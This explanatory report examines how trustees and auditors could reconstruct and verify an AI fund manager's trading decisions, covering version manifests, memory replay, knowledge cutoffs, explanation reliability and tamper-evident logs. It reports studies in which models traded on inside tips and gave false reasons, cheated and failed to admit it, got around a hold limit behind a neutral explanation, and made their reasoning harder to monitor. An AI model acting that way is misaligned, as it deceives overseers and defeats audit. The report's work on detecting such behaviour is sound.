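In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse, although its weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering.
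- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had taken its earlier steps.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. One test later showed a 3 percent drop in performance.

Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and engineers needed more than a week to find the bug.

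A fund could make any of these changes to an AI manager without touching the weights. It could also change the tool definitions (the descriptions of each tool given to the model), the memory, or the index the manager uses to search its memory. At Two Sigma, the alleged harm came from changes to the parameters used by approved code. The manifest therefore has to cover all the parts. A manifest for the Eastmoor sale, with a model rented from a fictional vendor, might look like this.

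| Component | Entry for decision D-418 | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Requested "harrow-4", vendor returned "harrow-4" | None |
| Standing instructions | Prompt file 31 | 5c1e… |
| Tool definitions | Set 12 | a07b… |
| Memory | State after change 907 | e94d… |
| Search index | State after change 907 | 18f3… |
| Settings | Reasoning effort high, no temperature sent | 77ac… |
| Fund's own software | Release 8.3 | c2d0… |
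| Vendor's serving software | Unknown | None |

The memory changes many times a day, so the fund would save the memory's position and hash with each decision instead of issuing a new manifest for every note. If several agents share the work, the manifest needs a set of entries for each agent. Ren and colleagues' list of things to observe includes which model served which task.

A hash can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can recreate the file from it, so the fund has to keep the files too. The software should calculate the hashes from the files it has loaded, because a manifest copied from a release plan would have missed the old code on Knight's eighth server.

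### What a model name proves

The vendor's software writes the model's name into each reply. The fund never receives the weights, so it can't hash them and has to rely on the name the vendor reports. In Khatchadourian's July 2026 replays, both vendors returned the names he had requested, but he notes that fixed settings don't prove a vendor ran identical computations each time.

Vendors design some model names to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that "chat-latest" switched to a new model snapshot in August, October and November 2026. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" switched in January and May.

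Asking for an exact version is safer but doesn't always work. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has routed requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the AI manager had run on 3.7 Flash, a reviewer who repeated the Eastmoor decision the morning after the sale could have sent an identical request and tested a different model. Which model answers can also depend on the host. Databricks, which resells access to models, began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash on 19 November, six weeks after Google made 3.6 Flash the replacement for 3.5 Flash.

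Anthropic has a stricter policy. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier refers to one fixed set of weights, and a new version gets a new identifier. But the company can still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

In August and September 2025, customers using the same Claude model names throughout saw significant differences in behavior. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, affecting 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes excluded the most likely token from consideration.

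A fund could look for such faults by sending the same test prompts every hour. With ten prompts, the chance that at least one would reach a wrongly configured server was 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 83 percent, in the worst hour, but only 8 percent at the initial rate. These figures assume that the router treats each prompt separately. Anthropic's router tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so ten prompts in one session might have been little better than one. The fund would also notice a fault only if an answer looked wrong, and Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Test prompts are still worth sending because they are much more likely to expose a replaced model than an intermittent fault.

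### How long a version stays available

The three vendors handle retirement differently, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent pages from OpenAI and Google.

| Vendor | Notice | Requests after retirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model, retired on 30 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Normally at least six months, but as little as two weeks for previews | Fail, although some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity | GPT-5, an August 2025 model, due to shut down on 11 December 2026 |
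| Google | In early 2026, 11 days for one preview and 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Go to a newer model in some cases and fail in others | Gemini 3.7 Flash, replaced after eight weeks |

Anthropic used to give more notice before retiring a model, normally six months according to an earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* page. Other hosts sometimes keep a model longer than Anthropic does. Databricks, for example, scheduled its retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 almost four months after Anthropic's.

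If the AI manager had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic, the trustees would have had 54 days after the Eastmoor sale to ask for a rerun. An auditor who began work on the 2026 accounts in January would be too late. The fund could partly solve this by replaying decisions as soon as the vendor announces a retirement. At the 28 cents per call used earlier, replaying 50 decisions 200 times each would cost $2,800. The fund can't know which decisions someone will question later, so it should choose the largest ones and a random sample of the rest.

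Other parts of a version can disappear with the model. OpenAI scheduled its store of customers' reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, and a fine-tuned model (one a customer has trained further for its own purposes) shuts down with the model it was based on. Some providers are also restricting sampling controls, which makes an exact repeat of a hosted manager's decision even less likely. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature.

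Retired weights may survive even when nobody outside the vendor can use them. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. The cost of keeping models running rises roughly in proportion to the number served, so Anthropic doesn't keep all its old ones available.

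The promise gives auditors no right to run a retired model and doesn't cover the old serving software, but it means the weights would still exist if a court ordered the vendor to rerun a decision. However, *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because outsiders might steal them or an AI might copy them out. A vendor that deleted a model for this reason would also destroy evidence about every fund that had used it.

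### Rebuilding Wednesday's memory

The fund controls the AI manager's memory, so it can restore an earlier state without the vendor's help. The fund saves a snapshot, a full copy of the manager's notes, every midnight and logs every change during the day. The records for the day of the Eastmoor sale might look like this.

| Record | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 00:00:00 | 212 notes, state after change 904 |
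| Change 905 | 07:31:10 | Add note M-324 |
| Change 906 | 08:02:45 | Replace the text of M-305 |
| Change 907 | 09:40:22 | Delete M-290 |
| Decision D-418 | 10:15:04 | Sell Eastmoor shares |
| Change 908 | 10:31:00 | Add note M-325 about the sale |

The reviewer loads the snapshot, applies changes 905 to 907 and stops. The result should be 212 notes with the hash e94d…, as in the manifest. If the hash matches, the reviewer has the memory as it stood at the time of the sale. The hash would differ if change 906 were missing from the log.

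The log has to contain the full new text of each note. It also has to number the changes in sequence, because the result of two edits to the same note within one second depends on their order. Frequent snapshots also limit the damage from a missing entry. With one snapshot a year, a change lost in January could make every later state that year unreliable.

A reviewer who restores the manager's notes also needs to restore the search that found them. Many search indexes use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. If the vendor retires that model, the reviewer can't convert a new search phrase into comparable numbers. Google shut down one such model, text-embedding-004, in January 2026. A fund should save the numbers for every note and for every search the manager made. The reviewer could then repeat the original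 searches but couldn't run new ones.

### If the manager keeps learning

Some AI managers might also learn by changing their weights, for example in a nightly training run on the day's news and results. The same method applies, but the snapshot is a checkpoint (a full saved copy of the weights), and the log contains the training data in the order the model received it.

Training on the same examples in a different order can produce a different model. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and training moves it halfway towards each new example. If the examples are 4 and then 8, the weight moves to 2 and then to 5. If they are 8 and then 4, it moves to 4 and stays there.

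The reviewer would also need the training code, its settings, the random seeds and the training software's running averages. Even then, rounding differences on another chip could produce slightly different weights. A checkpoint is therefore better evidence than instructions for recreating one. Its main drawback is size, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping five years of copies would cost as follows.

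| How often the fund saves a copy | Copies | Storage | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 20 | 20 terabytes | $400 |
| Every week | 260 | 260 terabytes | $5,200 |
| Every trading day | 1,260 | 1,260 terabytes | $25,200 |

Storing the weights at two bytes each would double these figures, and also saving the running averages would raise them further. A large fund could afford even the daily copies, but it has cheaper options. It could keep the main model fixed and train a small add-on of a billion weights. Five years of daily copies would then cost about $25 a month. Or it could save the full weights once a week and only their hash on other days. A reviewer would then repeat up to a week of training and compare the result's hash with the saved one to check whether the match was exact.

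A mistake is harder to trace when it comes from the manager's weights than when it comes from its notes. If the manager had learned the false Eastmoor report through training, there would be no note M-311 to find. The reviewer could run the decision 100 times on Sunday's checkpoint and 100 times on Monday's. If the manager sold in 4 of Sunday's runs and 93 of Monday's, Monday's training was responsible, but the reviewer would have to retrain the model without the false report to show that the report was the cause.

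### What did the model already know?

A reviewer who has identified the model still has to work out what it had learned in training. Vendors often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's knowledge is supposed to end. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) checked those dates by repeatedly asking 15 models which way the market had moved in each of a series of months from 2005 to 2026. The measured cutoff is the last month for which a model recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. Three small models did no better than guessing. Of the other twelve, seven had an official date from the vendor.

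| Model | Vendor's date | Measured date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 | 8 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months early |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months early |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months early |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 months early |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |
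| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month late |

A model's knowledge probably fades gradually toward its training cutoff because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so its training data contains little about the last few months. For this reason, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training data ran to July 2025, but its knowledge was most reliable only to January 2025.

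The model's stated training cutoff is January 2026, but its measured cutoff is October 2025, and the difference could change who is to blame for the Eastmoor sale. Suppose that in December 2025 the state regulator had fixed Eastmoor's allowed return until 2028, making Monday's report of a cut implausible. If the stated cutoff is right, the manager ignored a ruling that was in its training data. But the measured cutoff means the ruling was probably not in that data, so the fund should have supplied it.

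The measured date is still only a guide. Jia's test covers market movements, and a model might know about a ruling from a month whose market movements it can't recall. Changing the one-tenth threshold moved the date by at most a month for nine of the twelve models, but by up to nine months for one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and treats its release date as the only firm limit on how recent the information in its weights can be.

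The reviewer should therefore ask the same version of the model about the ruling itself, many times and without the news feed. Its answers are better evidence of what it knows than its claims about its knowledge, since *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared answers with claims on 2,226 facts and found that they can differ. The fund should run this test before the vendor retires the model. Jia's whole test cost only $19 to $30 for a mid-priced model.

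If the original model is no longer available and the reviewer uses its successor, hindsight may affect the result. A model trained in 2027 may keep the shares because its training data included the good profits Eastmoor reported on 13 October 2026. Jia tested six models from 2026 and found this kind of hindsight in all of them. When the prompt included the date, their forecasts for crisis months became more pessimistic relative to those for calm months. Hiding the date may not help, because GPT-5.5 correctly identified the year of every undated set of economic figures from before its cutoff.

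Jia also ran Qwen3.6-27B with the same weights in different number formats. Showing the model the date widened the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months by 19 percentage points in an 8-bit format and by 6 in a 16-bit format. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the format matters, but it is a good reason to record the format in the manifest.

### Frozen, continuously updated or rented

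A fund's choice of how to update its AI manager largely determines what a reviewer can rerun later.

| Policy | What a reviewer can rerun | Cost in performance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund holds the weights and releases a new version each quarter | Every version, if the fund also keeps the software and suitable chips | The model misses new patterns until the next release | The fund has to protect a few copies, and fixes may have to wait for testing |
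| The fund updates the weights continuously and saves checkpoints | Any saved checkpoint, and an approximation of the versions in between | Adapts fastest, but can also learn from noise | False data can enter the weights, and there are many copies to protect |
| The fund rents a hosted model | Only what the vendor still offers | Access to models whose weights aren't for sale, but changes come on the vendor's schedule | The vendor protects the weights but receives the fund's data |

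Freezing the weights reduces performance less than it might seem to, because a frozen manager still reads the morning's news and writes notes. It falls behind when markets start to behave in ways it never learned, or when a much better model comes out. A thief who copied the weights could also study them to predict the fund's orders until the next release.

Continuous updating has to bring a substantial gain to justify the extra work, including the daily approvals that ESMA's guidance implies. It also leaves less time to test each version, and a reviewer who finds a bad decision has to work out how many other versions had the same fault.

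For a public fund, quarterly releases seem the best default. The manager can still adapt from day to day through its memory, which is far easier to restore and correct than its weights. If the fund chooses a hosted model because it is much better, the contract should require the vendor to keep the exact version available until the auditors have finished with the year in which it was used. OpenAI has offered dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so such terms seem possible, at least for some customers.

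## Can an AI manager's own explanation serve as evidence?

An AI manager's explanation can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it can't establish on its own why the manager traded. In the Eastmoor record, the reason saved with the order was that the cut to the company's return "is not yet in the price". That may be why the manager sold, or it may only be a reason investors often give when they sell. In experiments, models have given false reasons for their decisions, and by late 2026 some of the newest models were revealing less in their written reasoning than older ones had.

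### Reasoning, summaries and later accounts

An AI manager can produce several explanations of the same sale. For Eastmoor, they might read like this.

| Explanation | When it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Before the model acts | "M-311 says the return will fall to 7%. My search found nothing, so others may have missed it. Sell 40% and keep the rest in case the note is wrong." |
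| Vendor's summary | In place of the reasoning text | "Weighed regulatory risk and decided to reduce the holding." |
| Reason sent with the order | As the model acts | "The cut to Eastmoor's return is not yet in the price. Reduce the holding by 40%." |
| Later account | When someone asks | "The fund had too much money in utilities." |

Only the reasoning text records the search that found nothing, which is the detail a reviewer would most want. A fund that rents its model from a vendor may never see that text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on running AI models are feasible, Anthropic's interface can return the raw reasoning, a summary, or only a signature, which is a code the fund can't read, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, as a deliberate safety measure. The fund should record which form it received so that nobody later mistakes a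 summary for the original.

The reason sent with an order can also leave out a lot. In autumn 2025, the AI company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in a live contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* prints Claude's reasoning text and final output for one bitcoin trade, with excerpts from the prompt. The reasoning text reviewed the account and six currencies, then settled on using 40 percent of the available cash with twentyfold leverage. The justification sent with the order covered bitcoin's price movements but not the size of the bet. Claude then held the position through 443 further evaluations. In the last one, the justification field was blank, although the reasoning text discussed the position at length.

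A later account is the weakest of the four. The model no longer has the calculations that produced the decision, so it can only write a plausible account from whatever records the fund saved. If the vendor has retired that version, a different model has to write the account. Even records the model wrote itself may not help much. In Nof1's trials, GPT-5 expressed uncertainty about how to apply a phrase from its own earlier trading plan.

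### When the stated reason is false

In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received an inside tip. According to Ren and colleagues, the model used the tip more often than not and generally gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The firmest instruction against illegal trading made such trades very rare but did not eliminate them. An auditor who relied on the report to the manager would have accepted a false reason, but could have found the tip in the model's inputs.

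GPT-4 is several generations old, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how often a current model would do this. But newer models also give unreliable accounts of their own misconduct. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably report this when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in these cybersecurity tests the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. When they acknowledged the actions, they often presented them as permitted. A fund that questioned its AI manager about a suspected breach could easily get the same kind of answer.

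Nof1 also found a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its stated explanation, in a test version of Alpha Arena rather than the live contest. The test version allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row and gave the model a one-line field for its thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then issued a command to set a new trading plan, entered a neutral explanation in the one-line field, and went back to holding. Nof1 describes only this episode and doesn't report how often such mismatches occurred. An auditor could have noticed from the list of actions that a new plan interrupted a run of holds without changing anything, but would have found nothing odd in the explanation.

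An explanation that sounds law-abiding doesn't show that the model followed the rules. Ren and colleagues cite a test of financial compliance in which models referred to the rules and still tried to place orders that broke them. In another study they cite, AI models set prices for competing firms, and the model whose reasoning text was most faithful to its decisions still charged more than the competitive price.

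### Do models know which inputs affect them?

A model can also give a wrong reason without hiding anything, because it may be unable to identify what drives its decisions. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested this with four small open models in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. The models had to predict which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay their loans, and which Hong Kong finance workers would fail to renew their licences.

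The researchers asked the model whether each numerical input, such as a financial ratio, had a positive, negative or neutral effect on the prediction. They then measured these effects on 250 cases per task with SHAP, which swaps inputs in and out in many combinations and divides the resulting change in the prediction among them. They classed an effect as positive if higher values of the input tended to raise the prediction. Guessing would match the measured effect about 33 percent of the time.

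| Model | Agreement when it gave only a label | Agreement when it also explained the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Asking for an explanation raised every model's average agreement, but agreement fell in four of the twelve model-task combinations. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged inputs by their names. For example, a model might rate "profit" as favorable because the word sounds like good news for a company, regardless of how it used the figure.

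This is only modest evidence about an AI manager built on a frontier model. The four models performed poorly on the tasks, and two did worse than guessing on the licence task. They also described each input's effect in general, whereas a manager explaining one sale can at least cite the news it has just read.

A model's stated confidence is no more reliable than its stated reasons. In Alpha Arena, Qwen3 Max routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but these levels seemed unrelated to trading results. Ren and colleagues also cite a test on prediction-market questions in which every model was overconfident and extra reasoning increased the overconfidence.

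### How much does written reasoning still reveal?

For a time, reasoning text looked like much better evidence than explanations a model produced afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that reasoning text can reveal an intention to misbehave, though imperfectly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that reading it can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their reasoning text, which suggested that they would also struggle to keep a motive out of it.

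By December 2026, the case for treating an AI manager's explanation as evidence was weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are fading. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are fading faster than the institute expected.

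凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out content they had been told to omit, although this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. Those tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

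OpenAI has seen the same trend in its own model, Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's finding that the model's reasoning text contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The post's author expects this kind of monitoring to get harder over time.

Selling a share after reading one note is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so an AI manager could decide to sell without writing down any of the steps. Any text it did write might only present a conclusion it had already reached. Ren and colleagues point out that when a model is trained on trading results, the reward shapes its reasoning text as well as its trades, so the text is not a record of how the model decided. A reviewer can still learn a lot from a bad motive stated in the reasoning text, but the absence of one is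 only weak evidence that the manager's motive was good.

### Looking inside the model

If the fund holds the weights, a reviewer can also examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading its prompt and writing its answer. The fund doesn't have to store this activity, because running the saved text through the same weights reproduces it almost exactly. The reviewer can use a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as a sign that the model is relying on a particular hint. Other tools translate the activity into text.

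*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) discusses both approaches for models that reason without words, but says it is unclear whether these approaches recover what written reasoning would have shown.

For now, an auditor should use a model's internal activity only to support a conclusion that other evidence already favours. A fund that rents its model would have to ask the vendor for records of that activity.

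### Why keep explanations at all?

The reason in the Eastmoor record is only two sentences long, but its mention of the cut in the allowed return led the reviewer to the note M-311. Without it, the reviewer would have had to test 14 news items, the price, the holding and every note the manager had read. The text is also evidence of what J. Okafor saw before approving the sale, whether or not the reason was true.

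Reasoning text can also reveal intent. If an AI manager taught itself to spoof, there would be no programmer to testify about the purpose, as Michael Coscia's did, and the reasoning text might be the only record of it. A log showing that a supervisor had read that text and let the manager continue could matter even more.

Explanations cost almost nothing to store. The bigger danger is that people tend to believe a fluent explanation, as Okafor may have done.

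### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an AI agent in five levels, from weakest to strongest, much as an auditor would. They class the agent's own account as a "management representation", the auditors' term for what a company's managers tell them.

| Level | Example from the Eastmoor sale | What it adds about the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The written reason | A claim |
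| Internal records | The log showing that the manager read M-311 | A source for the claim |
| Re-performance | 93 sales in 100 runs with the notes, 4 without | The notes affected the decision |
| Model inspection | A probe of the internal activity | Possible support |
| External confirmation | The broker's confirmation | Nothing |

An item's level depends on where it came from, how well tests support it and who could have altered it. A memory log that the agent can rewrite counts as the agent's own account, however detailed it is. Ren and colleagues conclude that each stage of the investment process needs at least one source of evidence that the agent doesn't control before anyone approves it.

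The ranking is a good guide to how easily the agent could have distorted the evidence, but not to how relevant the evidence is. The broker's confirmation ranks highest and establishes how many shares the fund sold, but it contains nothing about why the fund sold them. Re-performance is the best evidence available of the reason, and it should rank above model inspection until the inspection tools become more reliable.

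### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Xia and colleagues argue that trading agents' explanations will reflect what the agents did only if structured decision logs support them. Ren and colleagues suggest requiring every statement in any readable account of a decision to cite the records it rests on.

Claude's justification for the bitcoin trade shows why the reviewer has to check words as well as numbers. It cited three indicator values, and all three match the data in the prompt. But it also described the market as recovering "from oversold", a term traders usually apply when the relative strength index falls below 30. The index's lowest value in the bitcoin data that Nof1 printed was 35.8.

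Suppose the trustees also ask why the AI manager sold 400,000 Pellmore Water shares on the same Wednesday as Eastmoor. The following Monday, the manager replies that regulators were turning against utilities, that a takeover bid had pushed the price above its estimate of the company's value, and that Pellmore's debt had risen to 60 percent of its assets. The reviewer matches each claim to a logged item, checks when the item arrived, and reruns the decision 100 times without that item. With all the items included, the manager sells in 97 of 100 runs.

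| Claim | Logged item | Arrived | Sales without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators were turning against utilities | Notes M-311 and M-318 | Monday and Tuesday | 96 | Available, but made no measurable difference |
| The takeover bid made the shares expensive | News item N-9102 | Wednesday, before the sale | 12 | The bid affected the decision |
| Debt had risen to 60 percent of assets | Half-year accounts, N-9140 | Thursday | Not tested | Arrived too late |

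The accounts arrived the day after the sale, which is enough to reject the manager's claim about the debt without any reruns. The manager must have read them before it answered the trustees.

The notes might still have been a second reason that would have led to the sale without the bid. To check, the reviewer removes both the notes and the bid. The manager then sells in 10 of 100 runs, about the same as the 12 when only the bid was missing, so there is no sign that the notes mattered.

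The bid clearly mattered, but that doesn't confirm the manager's account of how. Suppose the manager's saved estimate of Pellmore's value was $24 a share and the bid was $27. The reviewer lowers the bid to $22, lowers the share price in the data to match, and reruns the decision 100 times. If the manager still sells in 91 of those runs, it was reacting to the existence of a bid, not to the valuation it cited.

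These tests start from what the manager mentioned, but in the insider-trading experiment GPT-4's report usually left out the real reason. The reviewer should therefore also test inputs that the account omits, and removing them in groups is quicker. If removing ten unmentioned items at once doesn't change the rate of selling, the reviewer can usually set all ten aside, although two items with opposite effects could cancel each other out. The reviewer should test analysts' ratings early, because Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models largely copied whatever rating a report contained, even a fake one.

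A second AI model could do much of the matching. Ren and colleagues propose that it have read-only access and come from a different model family, and that a person check the cited records before signing off on its findings. The human check matters because AI reviewers can rely on superficial clues. In the compliance test, AI monitors' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points when the researchers removed names that gave away each agent's role.

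## How could an outsider check that the records are complete and unaltered?

An outsider can easily detect later changes to a fund's records if the fund gave someone else a digital fingerprint of its log when the log was made. To find records that are missing or were false from the start, the outsider needs a second record that neither the AI manager nor its software wrote. Checking that a particular model produced a particular output is harder still and often requires the vendor's help.

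Nearly everything in decision record D-418 comes from the fund's own systems, so the trustees reviewing the Eastmoor sale have good reason to care whether those records are complete and unaltered. The records could be unreliable in four ways.

| What went wrong | How it might look in the Eastmoor case | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a record later | After Eastmoor reports good profits, an employee adds "unconfirmed" to note M-311 | A hash that the fund gave to an outsider on Monday |
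| Nobody made a record | The manager ran a second news search that found a correction, but the software didn't log it | The news supplier's own list of searches |
| The record was false from the start | The log says J. Okafor approved the sale, but nobody did | A separate system that records approvals |
| The record is true but describes the wrong computation | The fund ran the decision many times and saved only the run it liked | A random seed that the fund could not choose |

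### Storage that keeps the original

Since 1997, part of SEC Rule 17a-4 has set out how US brokers must store electronic records. At first it allowed only write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase, and the SEC had optical disks in mind. In 2003 the SEC also accepted hardware and software that together block changes, and in 2019 it accepted software alone (Federal Register, 2022).

The 2022 amendments allow a broker to use a system that permits changes instead, provided that the system keeps an audit trail of them. According to the eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, the trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time, the person responsible if there was one, and anything else needed to re-create the original. The SEC set 3 May 2023 as the compliance date.

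Write-once storage would stop the employee from editing note M-311, while an audit trail would allow the edit but keep the original. Some firms had asked for a looser rule requiring only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because it wanted a rule that examiners could test by checking whether a firm can produce the original of a changed record. A fund's auditor could run the same test by asking the fund to edit a harmless note and then produce the first version.

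The rule applies to brokers, so it would cover the broker's record of order P-7731 but not the AI manager's notes. It also covers only final records, so a broker that updates its list of the day's trades every few seconds needs an audit trail only for the finished daily list. If a fund likewise treated the midnight snapshot of its manager's memory as the final record, it would lose the state of the memory at 10:15, when the manager sold Eastmoor. The rule may change again, since Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the agenda includes possible changes to brokers' record-keeping.

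Even with storage rules, the outsider still has to trust the firm. An administrator could set up a new write-once store, copy altered records into it with false dates, and present it as the original. To detect this, the outsider would need evidence that dates from before the alteration.

### Hash chains and the hash held outside

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash. In a toy version where each log entry is a single digit, each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the new entry, and dividing by 97.

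| Entries | First hash | Second hash | Third hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 9 (the original) | 7 | 74 | 70 |
| 8, 4, 9 (first entry changed) | 8 | 84 | 73 |
| 8, 4, 6 (first and last entries changed) | 8 | 84 | 70 |

Changing the first entry changes every later hash, so an outsider who had kept only the number 70 would notice. But a forger who changes two entries can get back to 70, as the last row shows, so real systems need a better formula. The standard function SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

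A hash chain is of little use if the fund holds all of it. Someone who controls the whole log can change note M-311 and recompute every later hash in seconds, and the forged chain will pass every internal check. Signed logs have the same weakness, because the party that rewrites the log may also hold the signing key (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). The fund therefore has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor or a public timestamp service.

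If the fund did this every evening, the hash from Monday 5 October would cover note M-311, which the manager wrote that morning. An employee who altered the note on 13 October would have to build a chain that still led to Monday's hash. An alteration on Monday afternoon would go unnoticed, so lodging a hash every hour is safer. Five years of hourly hashes would take 1.4 megabytes, and the auditor would learn nothing about the trades from them.

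A dishonest fund could also keep two logs, giving hashes from one to its auditor and hashes from the other to its regulator. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing and recording agents' actions, issues a signed receipt that fixes an entry's place in the chain the verifier receives, but it acknowledges that the receipt gives no evidence about undisclosed logs. Some public logs reduce this risk by having several independent witnesses sign the same latest hash.

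### Proving that one entry belongs to a million

To check one entry in a chain, an outsider has to work through everything between that entry and the next lodged hash. A hash tree shortens this check considerably. With eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, then each pair of those results, until one hash remains. The fund lodges only that hash.

Suppose the fund wants to prove that entry 3 was in the log.

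1. The auditor hashes entry 3.
2. The fund supplies the hash of entry 4, and the auditor combines the two to get the hash for entries 3 and 4.
3. The fund supplies the hash for entries 1 and 2, and the auditor calculates the hash for entries 1 to 4.
4. The fund supplies the hash for entries 5 to 8, and the auditor calculates the top hash and compares it with the lodged one.

The fund supplied three hashes for a log of eight entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A manager that made 50,000 decisions a day would fill such a log in about 21 trading days.

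The tree would also let the trustees show decision D-418 to a court and prove that it was in the log on the day, without disclosing any of the other 1,048,575 entries.

### A perfect chain with missing entries

Neither structure can reveal that an entry was never written. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the manager sends two authorised orders. In the other, it also sends a third, unauthorised order and omits it from its log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the log alone which history happened, however carefully the fund signs and chains the entries.

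Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain would expose false records of a programming agent's work. They had the agent's software keep the chain over its own record, then made the software omit a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the chain's verification.

Entries can also go missing by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, it rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, yet every record looked complete. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

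Comparing a record with a second one is a better check than reading it carefully, because careful readers miss many alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the AI reader that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49 percent of the altered ones and 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 percent and 10 percent.

A ledger kept outside the agent's reach worked. A separate process logged everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, along with every program the agent started and every file it changed. Dai and colleagues then compared this ledger with the agent's own record. An item that appeared only in the ledger was an omission, and one that appeared only in the agent's record was a fabrication or a rewrite. On runs for which they had fixed the rules beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66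 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It found gaps in 15 of the 84, but these were calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. The deleted-calls experiment described earlier also needed a second log to find every deletion.

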